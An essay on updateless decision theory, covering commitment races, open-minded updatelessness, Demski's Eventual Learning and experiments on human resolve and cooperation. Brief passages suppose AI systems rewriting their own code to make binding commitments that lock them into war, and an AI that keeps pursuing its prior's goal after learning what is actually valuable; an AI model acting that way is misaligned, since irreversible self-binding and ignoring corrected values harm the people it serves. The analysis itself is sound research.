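If you would stop paying Omega once you knew the digit of π, you have a reason not to calculate it, because you would lose what you now expect to gain from being someone who pays. But knowledge is useful in many situations that you can't foresee. If you were sure that the only other use for the digit would be to answer a question on a quiz show, you could calculate it when the host asked and then make yourself forget it. Usually nobody knows in advance which facts will help and which will harm, so an agent has to weigh the possible benefits of learning against those of staying ignorant.

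If you learn everything first and then decide what to use, your decision will depend on what you have learned, including the digit. Some defenders of updatelessness deny that it ever requires ignorance. To them, learning means responding to news as your past self would have wanted, so an updateless agent can calculate any digit and still pay. This is a good answer when the past self could have formed a view about the case, but it is less helpful when the case would never have occurred to that self.

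Knowing more can also hurt a player if their opponent knows they know more. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each name a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they named. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The first player can predict the second perfectly, and the second knows this. The second can therefore name 9, confident that the first will foresee it and settle for 1.

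If ignorance gives players this sort of advantage, they have a motive to commit before they learn much. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The first to throw out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve or die. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash. A driver counts as first if the other already knows of her commitment when choosing, even if she didn't commit earlier by the clock.

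Kokotajlo worries about AI systems, which could bind themselves by changing their own code. He imagines two that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing the gains from a bargain. When they meet many years later, this difference locks them into a war. Becoming updateless is like making a great many such commitments at once, and the self who makes them may have thought about them for only a few seconds. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and he is now glad that he couldn't really bind himself.

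One suggested remedy is to make racing unprofitable. Suppose two players are dividing $10, and one has committed to getting $6 or leaving them both with nothing. The other thinks $5 is fair, so he agrees with a probability slightly below five in six. She can then expect slightly less than $5, so her commitment gains her nothing. But she may sincerely think $6 is fair and have adopted the same policy towards people who offer less. Then both will sometimes leave with nothing, even though neither is obviously bullying the other.

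*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* raises a similar difficulty about two UDT agents that meet. Each is "going in blind", since it chooses a policy before looking at how the other behaves, and it is unclear how they could come to predict or trust each other.

### A possibility that Alice overlooked

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, try to design an updateless agent that can recover from an early oversight. They want to keep advanced AI systems from making catastrophic commitments before they understand their situation. In their version of Chicken, a predictor foresees how Alice will respond to each of his moves, and then he moves first. Alice values the outcomes as follows:

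- she dares and he swerves: 0
- she swerves and he dares: −1
- both dare and they crash: −10

If Alice's policy is to dare whatever she sees, a normal predictor foresees this and swerves. If she would swerve on seeing him dare, he dares. But there may also be crazy predictors, who dare whatever they foresee. Let *p* be the probability, before the game, that Alice faces a crazy one. Her policies are then worth:

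- always daring: (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p
- swerving if he dares: −1

Swerving is better than always daring when *p* is more than 10%. Always daring is worth −0.5 if *p* is 5% and −2 if *p* is 20%. An agent that updated on seeing him dare would swerve however small *p* had been, because swerving is worth −1 and daring would then mean a crash.

Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare whatever happens and expects her opponent to swerve. When he dares, it occurs to her for the first time that he might be crazy. Her self before the game would endorse daring because it overlooked this possibility. A *closed-mindedly* updateless agent dares anyway. If she had instead just discovered a rule that made her planned move impossible, this approach might not tell her what to do. An *open-mindedly* updateless agent works out what prior she should have started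 with, given the possibilities she now knows about, and follows the policy that is best by that prior.

Alice still doesn't treat the predictor's daring as evidence that he is crazy. If she decides that she should have put the chance of a crazy predictor at 5%, she dares, and if she decides on 50%, she swerves. The version of herself whose endorsement counts never existed, and combines the evidence she had at the start with her current understanding of what could happen. Meacham's cohesive decision theory allows her to use such a version, since it lets people estimate their initial credences.

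A normal predictor can exploit Alice's willingness to revise her plan. If he foresees that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, he dares in order to make her think of them. She then gets −1 against him, instead of the 0 she would have got by sticking to her original plan. Macé and colleagues therefore consider a variant in which she refuses to revise her plan whenever doing so would leave her open to exploitation. She then keeps daring, and normal predictors swerve. But if she thinks the chance of a crazy predictor should have been 50%, always daring is worth −5 by her revised prior, while swerving is worth −1. Macé and colleagues conclude that an agent whose awareness grows can't always be both ex ante optimal and safe from exploitation, and they prefer ex ante optimality.

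This seems to allow commitment races again, because a bully need only threaten Alice in a way she had never imagined. Defenders of open-mindedness answer that she would have wanted to give in to such threats even if she had known about them from the start, so other players gain only by teaching her things she would have wanted to know. This answer holds if her revised prior is sound, but it is less reassuring if a player who behaves wildly can also persuade her that she should have thought wild behaviour likely.

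The answer therefore depends on how much probability the new possibility should have had. According to a popular rule called *reverse Bayesianism*, the possibilities you already knew about should keep their relative odds. If you thought rain was twice as likely as snow before you had heard of hail, you should still think so afterwards. Some philosophers reject this as a general rule, because discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Even where the rule works, it doesn't determine how likely hail is, so it can't give Alice the probability she needs, which is the probability of a crazy predictor.

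Alice might divide her confidence equally among the kinds of predictor she can think of. If she thinks of two kinds, normal and crazy, the crazy kind gets 1/2 and she swerves. If she distinguishes nineteen kinds of normal predictor, perhaps by temperament, the crazy kind gets 1/20 and she dares. Her choice changes only because she sorted the predictors differently, which makes her reconstructed prior look arbitrary. Critics also doubt that people can cleanly separate what they have observed from what they have worked out by thinking. Alice is supposed to ignore having seen a crazy predictor dare but keep the idea of such a predictor, even though she got the idea from seeing it.

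### How long to keep paying

Open-minded agents revise a prior that left out a possibility. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that agents may also need to stop using a prior that included every possibility but gave some too much weight.

Suppose Omega asks you for $100 every week because the same coin landed heads. If it had landed tails, Omega would have given you $10,000 for every week in which you would have paid. Under UDT, you should pay every time, since the calculation never changes. After fifty years you would have paid $260,000 for the sake of a branch that didn't happen. Demski expects people to feel foolish by about the hundredth week. Some readers said they would happily keep paying, and one compared the case to a single meeting at which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski came to think that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition.

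Demski also describes Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to behave as an ordinary updating agent would. Suppose your prior gives Lizard World and Earth equal probability, and the lizards pay $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega on Earth. A policy of paying Omega is worth ½ × $4,950, or $2,475, and a policy of refusing is worth ½ × $10,000, or $5,000. A fully updateless agent therefore refuses to pay Omega, and keeps refusing no matter how long it has lived on Earth without seeing a lizard.

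A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objects that ordinary agents can have similar trouble. Someone might avoid apples all her life because her prior makes it likely that God will reward her for it after death. The commenter thinks the solution in both cases is a reasonable prior, and that finding one is a job for philosophy. Demski agrees that the problems are similar but thinks UDT's is worse, because an updating agent has ways of dealing with strange beliefs that don't help UDT with Lizard World. Another reader suggests that worlds with the opposite rewards might cancel out Lizard World. Demski admits overstating the problem but doubts that everything would cancel.

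Demski considers a rule called *Eventual Learning*, without fully endorsing it. The agent follows UDT, but its prior includes everything it had learned up to some earlier date, and that date keeps moving forward. For example, the version of you whose endorsement counts might always be you a year ago. You would pay Omega for a year and then stop, because by then even your self of a year ago would know that the coin had landed heads. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, you would keep paying. You would also stop worrying about lizards after a year on Earth.

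A committed updateless agent would object that this rule ignores good reasons to pay, since the payments are still worthwhile by the agent's prior. Demski answers that those reasons are good only if the prior is good. Another worry is that an agent following Eventual Learning would want to make itself more updateless. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that UDT agents would keep their own decision rule either. In 2025, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport sketched some basic results of that kind for several versions of UDT.

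The branches might also bargain with each other instead of deferring to a single judge. Suppose Omega will come five times about the same coin and you start with $500. Under one standard rule, Nash bargaining, the heads and tails selves should choose the number of payments that makes the product of their final wealth as large as possible:

| Payments | Tails self has | Heads self has | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
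| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Under this rule you pay twice and then refuse, which may be closer to what most people would find reasonable than always or never paying. But the tails self has nothing to offer in return, so the heads self has no reason to bargain with him unless the payments are part of a larger deal. Demski acknowledges this and offers the calculation only as a toy example.

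Demski also argues that people should be willing to revise their prior because they don't know exactly what it is. Suppose we are building an AI to act on human values and the human prior, and we have narrowed that prior down to two candidates. If one of them would lead to catastrophe, we would want the AI to find out which is correct and discard the other. Demski thinks we are in a similar position, since we are still working out which prior we endorse.

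A reader replied that ordinary UDT can handle this, because "find out, then act on the answer" is itself a policy. Demski responded with an example of an AI that gives equal chances to two hypotheses about what is valuable, puppies or rainbows. In each hypothesis's world, it can make rainbows worth 100 or puppies worth 90. If each hypothesis values only what happens in its own world, making whatever is valuable there is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, and making rainbows everywhere is worth 50, so the AI acts on what it learns. If each hypothesis also values what happens in the other world, making rainbows everywhere is worth ½ × 200 = 100, which is more than 95, so the AI makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are valuable. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors" and thinks that a broad prior will contain some.

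Another commenter would keep the prior for questions about physics but learn freely about logic. This is close to consulting the logical ancestor, who pays when the outcome depends on a coin flip but refuses when it depends on a known digit of π. This approach avoids deferring to a self who was merely bad at arithmetic. However, the ancestor still needs a prior about the physical world, including how likely the lizards are.

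## Do people act on the endorsement of their past and future selves?

People can remember what they decided last week or imagine how they will feel next year, though they cannot consult a self who has observed nothing. They often seem to act on these memories and predictions, as when they keep resolutions, stick to diets or pay into pensions.

Saving for retirement or keeping to an old plan fits the endorsement criterion only if the other self's approval moves the person to do it and she would otherwise do something else. Most people who save for retirement already care about their old age, so they have a present reason to save. A man who keeps to last week's plan because it hasn't occurred to him to reconsider isn't moved by anyone's approval. To test the criterion properly, an experimenter would have to find out what someone would choose with no earlier preference, then see whether she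 chooses differently when her earlier self preferred something else.

### Experiments on keeping a plan

Economists have mostly studied this with two-stage gambles. They sort people into naive choosers, who do whatever looks best at each stage, and the sophisticated and resolute choosers described earlier.

In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito (2007) gave 50 students at the University of York twelve problems. One of them starts with a choice between a ticket and a gamble. The ticket has a 25% chance of paying £31 and otherwise pays £1. The gamble has a 75% chance of ending immediately with nothing. Otherwise, the student chooses again, between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50.

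Seen from the start, gambling and then taking the risk gives a 20% chance of £50, while gambling and then taking the sure money gives a 25% chance of £30. Suppose a student likes the 20% chance of £50 best, but would prefer the certain £30 if she got as far as the second choice. What she does depends on her type:

- If she is naive, she gambles and then takes the £30. Overall she has a 25% chance of £30 and otherwise gets nothing, which is plainly worse than the ticket.
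- If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and takes the ticket.
- If she is resolute, she gambles and then takes the 80% chance of £50, although she would now prefer the £30.

The students also bid in auctions for the right to play each problem. Hey and Lotito classified each student as the type that best fitted their choices and bids, and counted 25 as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated. They had expected resolve to be difficult, and suspect it was common because students had to spend 15 minutes on each set of four problems, long enough to work out a plan and see its advantages.

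This is weaker evidence of resolve than it seems. Naive and resolute students see a problem the same way at the start, so Hey and Lotito's model predicts the same bids and first choices for both. Only six of the 24 observations on each student can distinguish the two types. Hey and Lotito also report that people give different answers 25–35% of the time when asked the same question twice. One of the fits for a particular student gave probabilities of 63% naive, 31% sophisticated and 6% resolute.

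People who maximise expected utility never want to change their plan in gambles like these, so their choices also can't show which of the three types they are. Hey and Lotito found 28 students whose choices clearly departed from expected utility. Of these, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and one sophisticated.

Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a different task with 71 people in Rome, mostly students. Each person divided €40 between Left and Right. The computer picked a side at random, with known chances, and the person lost the money on the other side. The person then divided what remained between Left and Right, and the computer picked again. Each person faced 27 such problems and received the winnings from one of them. They also added a fourth type, the myopic chooser, who treats the first division as though it were the last.

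They calculate what various people would do if Left had a 60% chance every time. Someone who is moderately averse to risk and gives small chances too much weight would act as follows:

- naive: put €25.55 on Left, then €12.78 of that on Left
- resolute: put €25.55 on Left, then €18.33 of that on Left
- sophisticated: put €20 on Left, then €10 of that on Left

Of the 71 subjects, 39 fitted the resolute type best, 16 the sophisticated, nine the naive and seven the myopic. But for 35 of the 71, no type fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5% level. When Hey and Panaccione tested their method on simulated choosers, it classified myopic ones as resolute 12% of the time.

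Resolve is also hard to distinguish from having no temptation to change. By Hey and Panaccione's formula, someone with the same attitude to risk who weighs the chances correctly would put €27.69 on Left and then €19.17. She acts on her present preferences at both stages, but her choices differ from the resolute person's by only €2 and €1 when rounded to whole euros, as the experiment required. To address this, Hey and Panaccione looked separately at the 35 people whose choices clearly departed from expected utility, and 24 of them best fitted the resolute type.

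Later experiments have given very different results. Georgalos (2020), in *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, showed 58 people a machine that blew coloured balls around too quickly to count. They divided tokens among blue, red and yellow, learned that one colour had been ruled out as the winner, and could then redivide their remaining tokens. Caferra, Hey and colleagues, in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, kept the Rome design but replaced the stated chances with moving squares of two colours, from which people had to guess the odds. They tested 58 people with real money at stake and another 58 without.

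| Experiment | People | Expected utility | Naive or myopic | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito | 50 | not a separate type | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Hey and Panaccione | 71 | not a separate type | 23% | 23% | 55% |
| Georgalos | 58 | 48% | 16% | 31% | 5% |
| Caferra and colleagues, paid | 58 | 57% | 5% | 2% | 36% |
| Caferra and colleagues, unpaid | 58 | 67% | 9% | 0% | 24% |

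Among people who didn't fit expected utility, about one in ten was resolute in Georgalos's experiment, compared with more than eight in ten in Caferra and colleagues' paid group. Both experiments had unknown odds, so those can't explain the difference. It may be because people in Georgalos's experiment divided their tokens among all three colours at the start, which made their plans visible. In the Rome design, people don't say how they intend to divide the money later, so the researchers have to infer the plan from a model.

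Asking people about their plans would create other problems. Hey and Lotito point out that people have no incentive to answer honestly unless they must carry out the plan, and then they can't change their minds. The question might also make them think they ought to plan.

### Changing a bet after learning more

*Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the test the criterion needs. Its 157 subjects in Rotterdam first bet on the colour of a card from a bag of 100, winning €10 if they were right. They knew that 33 cards were red and the rest were an unknown mix of blue and yellow. Many people prefer to bet on red in this situation because they know its chances, even though blue and yellow average slightly better odds.

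They then bet on a second bag, which held 200 numbered cards. Half the cards were odd and half were even, with the same mixture of colours in each half. Before the draw, everyone chose one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even. Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even gives exactly 67 chances in 200, whatever the mixture, because fewer blue cards means more yellow ones. Betting on red for both gives only 66.

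After the draw, the subjects learned whether the card was odd or even and could choose again. If it was odd, someone who had chosen blue for odd and yellow for even was now betting on an unknown number of blue cards, and her yellow bet no longer protected her. Her choice with the first bag suggested what she would want if she were facing this decision for the first time, but her self before the draw had endorsed staying with blue.

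Twenty-two of the people who disliked unknown odds had made a protected bet of this kind. After learning whether the card was odd or even, 17 switched to red and only four kept to their plan. This suggests that people give little weight to an earlier self's endorsement when it conflicts with what they now prefer.

However, the conflict was very mild. Red was worth only 5 cents less than blue or yellow on average, and nobody knew in advance that there would be a second choice, so no one had resolved not to change colour. The four who kept their bets may also have done so out of inertia or by mistake. Across all 157 subjects, about two-thirds made the same choice before and after the news, but most of them had no clear wish to change.

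### Asking for a deadline

People who expect their plans to fail sometimes look for a way to bind themselves. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch studied this with professionals taking a course at MIT. The students had to write three papers and could set their own deadlines, with a penalty for lateness. Early deadlines earned no extra marks, and students could have set all three for the last day, but most chose earlier dates. Students in another class, where the teacher set evenly spaced deadlines, did better.

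These students seem to have doubted that deciding in September to write a paper by October would be enough to make them write it. In the terms of the gambling experiments, they were sophisticated. A resolute student wouldn't have needed the penalty, just as a resolute hitchhiker wouldn't have needed to buy a $50 bond.

The deadlines don't show that the September self's wishes had no influence, since a student might expect those wishes to influence her later but not enough to overcome a busy week. Students who chose the last day weren't necessarily resolute, because some may have failed to foresee that they would put off the work. Once there is a penalty, handing in the paper on time no longer tests the criterion, because avoiding the penalty is a present reason to do it.

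### When one lapse predicts the next

Many people keep resolutions even when they face no penalty for breaking them. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has an explanation that doesn't require them to defer to an earlier self. He starts from evidence that people value rewards much less when they have to wait, and that the drop is steepest at short delays. So a smaller reward can look better than a larger, later one when the smaller one is close enough.

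Suppose a reward's present value is its size divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives. An evening's drinking is worth 60 to a woman when it happens, and a clear head the next day is worth 100. A week beforehand, she prefers the clear head. When the evening comes, she prefers to drink. But if she thinks that drinking tonight means drinking on the next three evenings too, she compares two sets of four rewards:

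| What she compares | Drinking | Clear head |
|---|---|---|
| One evening, a week away | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| This evening only | 60 | 50 |
| Four evenings, starting now | 125 | 128.3 |

Ainslie calls the resulting resolutions *personal rules*. Each time a person keeps such a rule, she has more reason to expect that she will keep it again, and each lapse gives her less reason to expect it. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a person's successive selves, in which one self's defection can lead the others to defect.

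If this is what happens, she stays sober because of what tonight's choice means for the following nights, which is a present reason even though her self of last week would also approve. If a lapse would discourage her and make her drink tomorrow, both CDT and EDT give her a reason to avoid it. If it would merely reveal that she is going to drink tomorrow anyway, only EDT does.

Personal rules also offer a way to test whether people act on an earlier self's endorsement. Suppose a woman has a rule against drinking. If she keeps it because one lapse would predict more, she should be tempted to drink on occasions that clearly don't count, such as a wedding or a night abroad, because drinking then is weak evidence of what she'll do on ordinary evenings. If she keeps it only because her earlier self would endorse abstaining, she should still abstain on those occasions, provided that her earlier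 self intended no exceptions.

The economists Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec explain self-control through *self-signalling*, which means learning about your own character from what you do. Suppose a woman is unsure whether she is disciplined, and being disciplined is worth 20 to her. Her dislike of running in the rain counts for 5 against going, but a run would leave her 80% confident that she is disciplined, while staying at home would leave her 30% confident. The extra 50 percentage points of confidence are worth 10 to her, so she runs. She does it for the satisfaction of learning something good about herself, even if nobody else finds out and the run makes her no fitter.

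In Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's model, what an act reveals about a person matters because their later self will use it. People remember what they did better than they remember how strong the temptation was. A man who gives in tonight may later take this as evidence that his will is weak, decide that further effort is pointless and give up. People therefore resist temptation partly to protect their later confidence. The same concern can lead them to follow rules too rigidly, because they worry that even a harmless exception will later look like weakness.

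Both explanations involve other selves, but neither needs their endorsement as a separate motive. Bodner and Prelec's runner wants good news about her character, and Bénabou and Tirole's man wants to avoid giving up in future. Both would have the same reason to act even if they had made no resolution. A resolution might still affect them, because failing to do something you planned is stronger evidence of a lack of discipline than failing to do something you never planned.

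### Resolutions, plans and promises to oneself

Philosophers who write about willpower often give the earlier decision a more important role. Richard Holton thinks a resolution is an intention that a person forms partly to withstand desires she expects to have later. Temptation can change her judgement as well as her desires, so she may come to believe that another drink would be best. She keeps her resolution by not reopening the question. Holton thinks this can be rational because people do better if they tend not to reconsider their resolutions when tempted.

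This comes close to the endorsement criterion, because she would take the drink if she reconsidered, and her earlier decision stops her. But if she trusts that decision because she judges better when sober, she is deferring to someone better placed to judge, as she might when following her own note about not lending money to a cousin. If she refuses automatically, the resolution has caused her to abstain, but her reason isn't that her earlier self would approve.

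A person would clearly fit the criterion only if she reconsidered, concluded on reflection that having the drink is better, and still refused for the sake of her earlier self. Holton's defence of not reconsidering doesn't cover her, because she has reconsidered.

In Michael Bratman's theory of planning, people have other reasons to keep to their intentions. Someone who has decided to spend August in Spain can book flights, arrange for a neighbour to feed the cat and stop comparing countries. She would lose these benefits if she reconsidered every morning. These ordinary benefits explain why people usually shouldn't reconsider their plans, but they give her little reason to go to Spain if war breaks out there.

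For cases of temptation, Bratman adds a *no-regret condition*. Roughly, it supports sticking to a plan if, at the end, you would be glad you had stuck to it and would regret having given up. A woman who has resolved not to drink will probably meet this condition the next morning. Someone who has resolved to drink Kavka's toxin won't meet it, because the money will already be his and he would only regret being ill. The same seems true of a hitchhiker who feels no gratitude, and of someone who has paid Omega after heads. The condition therefore gives your future self's view some weight in what you do now, but not in the cases where an updateless agent differs most from an ordinary one.

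Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, argues that Bratman's condition must take account of whether people can trust themselves. He thinks that when you commit yourself to act, you aim to be at one with a "twice-future" self, who will look back on both your decision and your act. For example, a woman who decides in January to go running every morning aims to be at one with her April self, who can compare that decision with what she did on cold mornings in February. Hinchman denies that her January and February selves need to share a general principle, which the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's theory requires.

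The woman in February has a present reason to run if she cares how she will see herself in April. Without that concern, it is unclear why her future opinion should make her run.

Someone might say that she promised herself to do something. A promise to a friend gives the friend a claim, and usually only the friend can release you from it. When you promise yourself something, you are both the person who made the promise and the person who can release you from it, so it seems that you can release yourself whenever you want. Hinchman notes that you can make an insincere promise to another person, but it isn't obvious how you could make an insincere commitment to yourself. This makes a private commitment look more like a decision than like an ordinary promise.

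People sometimes feel guilty about breaking promises to themselves, but guilt is a present motive, like the pride of Kavka's characters. A better candidate for the criterion would be someone who could break the promise without guilt or loss of confidence, but kept it because she had made it in January. It would be hard to show that anyone is like this, since people may have such feelings without mentioning them.

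### Revenge as a threat carried out

Some writers on updatelessness regard retribution as a local human form of it. In the earlier example, Alice's best policy was to threaten Bob with revenge for theft and mean it. Anger makes her carry out the threat when she would decide against it if she weighed the consequences again.

But if Alice is angry, she *wants* Bob to suffer. Her desire gives her a present reason to take revenge, so she meets the behavioural definition of "UDT-like" without meeting the endorsement criterion. She needn't have made a threat, worked out its value or imagined what her earlier self would want. Evolution may have favoured vengeful people because others were afraid to wrong them. In that case, natural selection played a role similar to choosing a policy, and Alice follows that policy because of feelings she inherited.

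Anger also approximates an updateless policy poorly. If Bob would steal from vengeful people as often as from forgiving ones, a policy of revenge would only add to Alice's losses. An updateless Alice would then let the theft go, but an angry Alice might still pursue him. She might also fail to pursue a thief she likes, even if a firm reputation for revenge would have deterred him.

To find out whether her earlier self's endorsement matters to Alice, we would have to remove her anger and any other reason she has to punish Bob. Suppose she takes a pill that leaves her calm, and nobody will ever learn what she does. She fits the criterion if she still takes revenge because her self before the theft would have wanted her to. If she goes home instead, then anger had been her motive for revenge.

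People might resemble updateless agents in a looser way. They seem to rely on many habits and rules of thumb to make decisions, and some of these change much more slowly than their beliefs about their immediate situation. In one proposed model, a simple, slow-learning part of the agent recommends policies that the rest of the agent carries out. For example, Alice might keep up a feud for years after it had stopped protecting her, then gradually conclude that feuds are a mistake and give them up. This resembles Demski's Eventual Learning, in which the agent's prior catches up with what it has learned. A person like this would often act as an earlier self would have wanted, but only because her habits hadn't yet changed.

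## Do people choose as if others like them were choosing with them?

People can remember their earlier selves, but they have no exact copies elsewhere and have never met the people they would have been if a coin had landed the other way. Psychologists and economists can only study the nearest substitutes, which are strangers who resemble the chooser and outcomes that might have happened.

As with earlier selves, the test is whether the other version's wishes change what a person does when she has no other reason to change. But people have many other reasons to cooperate with strangers. They may like fairness, worry about their reputation or misunderstand the game. They may also expect others to do whatever they do, which psychologists call *social projection*. An EDT agent who expects this already has a reason to cooperate, without anyone's endorsement.

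### Cooperating without knowing the other move

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky report what people do in a prisoner's dilemma when they know the other player's move and when they don't. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu (2025), in *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games*, give the share who cooperated, along with the results of a later replication:

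| What the player knew | Shafir and Tversky | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% | 9% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% | 16% |
| Nothing about the other player's move | 37% | 34% |

Among Shafir and Tversky's players, 3% cooperated when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. The other player must have made one of those two moves, so if people chose as they do once they know, the last figure would be between 3% and 16%. A quarter of the participants defected against both a known defector and a known cooperator, but cooperated when they didn't know which they faced.

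Reputation doesn't explain this, because a player has the same reputation at stake in each case. A preference for fairness doesn't explain it either, because it should show most clearly towards someone who has already cooperated.

Evidential reasoning does fit. An EDT agent cooperates while the other player's move is unknown if she thinks he is likely enough to match her (above 75% with the payoffs used earlier). Once she learns his move, her choice is no longer evidence about it, so she defects. Shafir and Tversky noticed the similarity to Newcomb's problem, but they regard both as cases in which people fail to think through each possibility. On their account, the advantage of defecting is obvious when you consider the other player's moves one at a time, but unclear when either is still possible.

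Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, provides some evidence that people choose as if others like them were choosing with them. She asked some players to predict the other player's move before choosing their own. In her first experiment, 77.5% cooperated when they simply chose, and 55% when they predicted first. In her second, the figures were 62.5% and 42.5%. Predicting gave players no new information, but thinking about the other player's move as a separate question lowered cooperation by at least 20 percentage points.

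Predicting the other player's choice has the opposite effect in another game Busemeyer and colleagues describe, in which one player moves first. If she defects, both get 10. If she cooperates, the second player can cooperate, which gives each of them 14, or defect, which gives him 17 and her 7. So cooperating is her better choice if she thinks he is more than about 43% likely to cooperate. Participants expected 51% of second players to cooperate. Among first players, 55% of those who made a prediction cooperated, compared with 28% of those who made none. In both games, making a prediction moved people towards the act that paid better.

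This suggests that many of those who cooperated without knowing the other player's move hadn't thought the game through. They can't all have been guessing, since 77.5% is well above half. But Croson found the same kind of effect in a game that wasn't a dilemma, so the hope that like-minded players will cooperate can't be the whole explanation.

Some social projection probably occurs too. Croson's figures imply that about two-thirds of the cooperators in her first experiment predicted that the other player would cooperate, against fewer than one in five defectors. They might have expected cooperation because they meant to cooperate, or cooperated because they expected it. In a later experiment by Tesar, people who chose before predicting cooperated 65% of the time, and 52% predicted cooperation. When people predicted first, the figures were 42% and 39%. Cooperating seems to have made people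 expect others to cooperate. But people's choices and predictions were less closely correlated when they chose first, whereas projection should have made them more closely correlated.

The endorsement criterion isn't needed to explain any of this cooperation. A better test is the case where a player has learned that the other cooperated. EDT then gives her no reason to cooperate, but the other player still wants her to, and if she thought the two of them reasoned alike, she would also have wanted this before she learned the other's choice. Only 16% cooperated in this case, and some of them presumably wanted to return a favour.

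### Voting as a sign of how others will vote

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but don't cause it. In their first experiment, 38 undergraduates put a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of old graduate-student notes whose accuracy the site's owner doesn't vouch for, gives more of the design. The students heard that there are two types of heart, one linked to better health and a longer life. Half heard that people with the healthy type can stand the cold for longer after exercise, and half heard the opposite.

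On the second try, almost all the students changed how long they kept their arm in the water, in whichever direction suggested a healthy heart. The exercise can't explain this, because the two groups changed in opposite directions. Holding an arm in water doesn't alter anyone's heart, so these students acted as an EDT agent might, although perhaps without realising it.

In the second experiment, people imagined that they supported Party A in an election. Party A and its rival each had four million supporters, and another four million voters were independent. Some participants read that the two parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates and the independents would decide the result. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its supporters to the polls would win. The second group was more likely to say they would vote, and more likely to think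 that their own decision would affect whether other supporters voted.

One ballot adds one vote to Party A's total in either story. The story changes how much a supporter expects her choice to affect the total only if she thinks of that choice as bringing many other votes with it. But she might also respond to the story because she feels a stronger duty to vote when her party needs a high turnout, or because she thinks it unfair to leave the work to others. Wikisum adds that people may not do in a real election what they said on a questionnaire they would do.

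Even if the voters did see their choice as causing or signalling the choices of others, they weren't deferring to those others. A woman who sees her vote this way still votes because she wants Party A to win. If she believes, wrongly, that her vote will cause a million like-minded people to vote, she has a good reason to vote under CDT. If she thinks it is only a sign that they will, she has one under EDT.

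Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, suggest that people are likely to reason like this only if the situation is vague enough to let them treat their own deliberate acts as mere symptoms. They tested this idea in four experiments in which people tracked dots. An election is fairly vague, but Newcomb's problem specifies exactly what caused what, so the cold-water results may be a poor guide to how people would choose there.

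### How would anyone know how alike they are?

To reason this way carefully, a voter would need to know how many people decide as she does and how closely their choices follow hers. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai counts this among the problems that UDT has raised but not solved. A UDT agent that could read its own source code and the other player's could ask precisely what the other program outputs, supposing that its own program outputs "cooperate" for a given input.

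A human player has no such text. She doesn't know which features of her brain will produce her choice, let alone whether a stranger shares them. She can examine her reasons, as Oesterheld suggests, but the students who held their arms in cold water show that people's stated reasons may leave out what led them to act.

Dai also mentions a puzzle about players who can't identify one another. Suppose a computer randomly pairs members of a population in which nine in ten are UDT agents and the rest follow CDT. With the payoffs used earlier, the UDT agents are right to cooperate, since they average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 instead of the 2 they would get if they all defected. But the CDT agents average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. So a person who can't tell how others make decisions may find that the policy her counterparts would endorse is good for them as a group but leaves her worse off than the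 defectors.

How often people make the same choice can be a misleading measure of how alike they are. If 37% of players cooperate, two players choosing independently will make the same move about 53% of the time, because 0.37² + 0.63² is roughly 0.53. Such chance matches give an EDT agent no reason to cooperate.

A few people interested in cooperation with distant agents have looked for a rough answer by comparing their choices with ones they made in the past. One chess player took 25 positions with no obvious best move from games he had played online a month earlier, and chose a move for each. He had expected to pick the same move as before about 80% of the time, but did so in 10 of the 25 positions (40%).

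An Othello player did something similar in 2020 with twenty games from 2015. The player picked the 2015 move again in 57% of 144 positions, and in 76% the old move was at least among those that still seemed plausible. The player's chance-corrected score implies that random legal moves would have matched about 16% of the time.

This self-similarity experiment assumes that few people are more like you than you were five years ago, so the match with your past self puts a rough upper limit on your match with strangers. This doesn't quite hold for board games, because two champions who both find the best move will agree with each other more often than a weak player agrees with her past self. We also can't compare the 57% with the 75% needed to justify cooperating, because Othello usually offers more than two moves, and both selves may have chosen a move simply because it was good.

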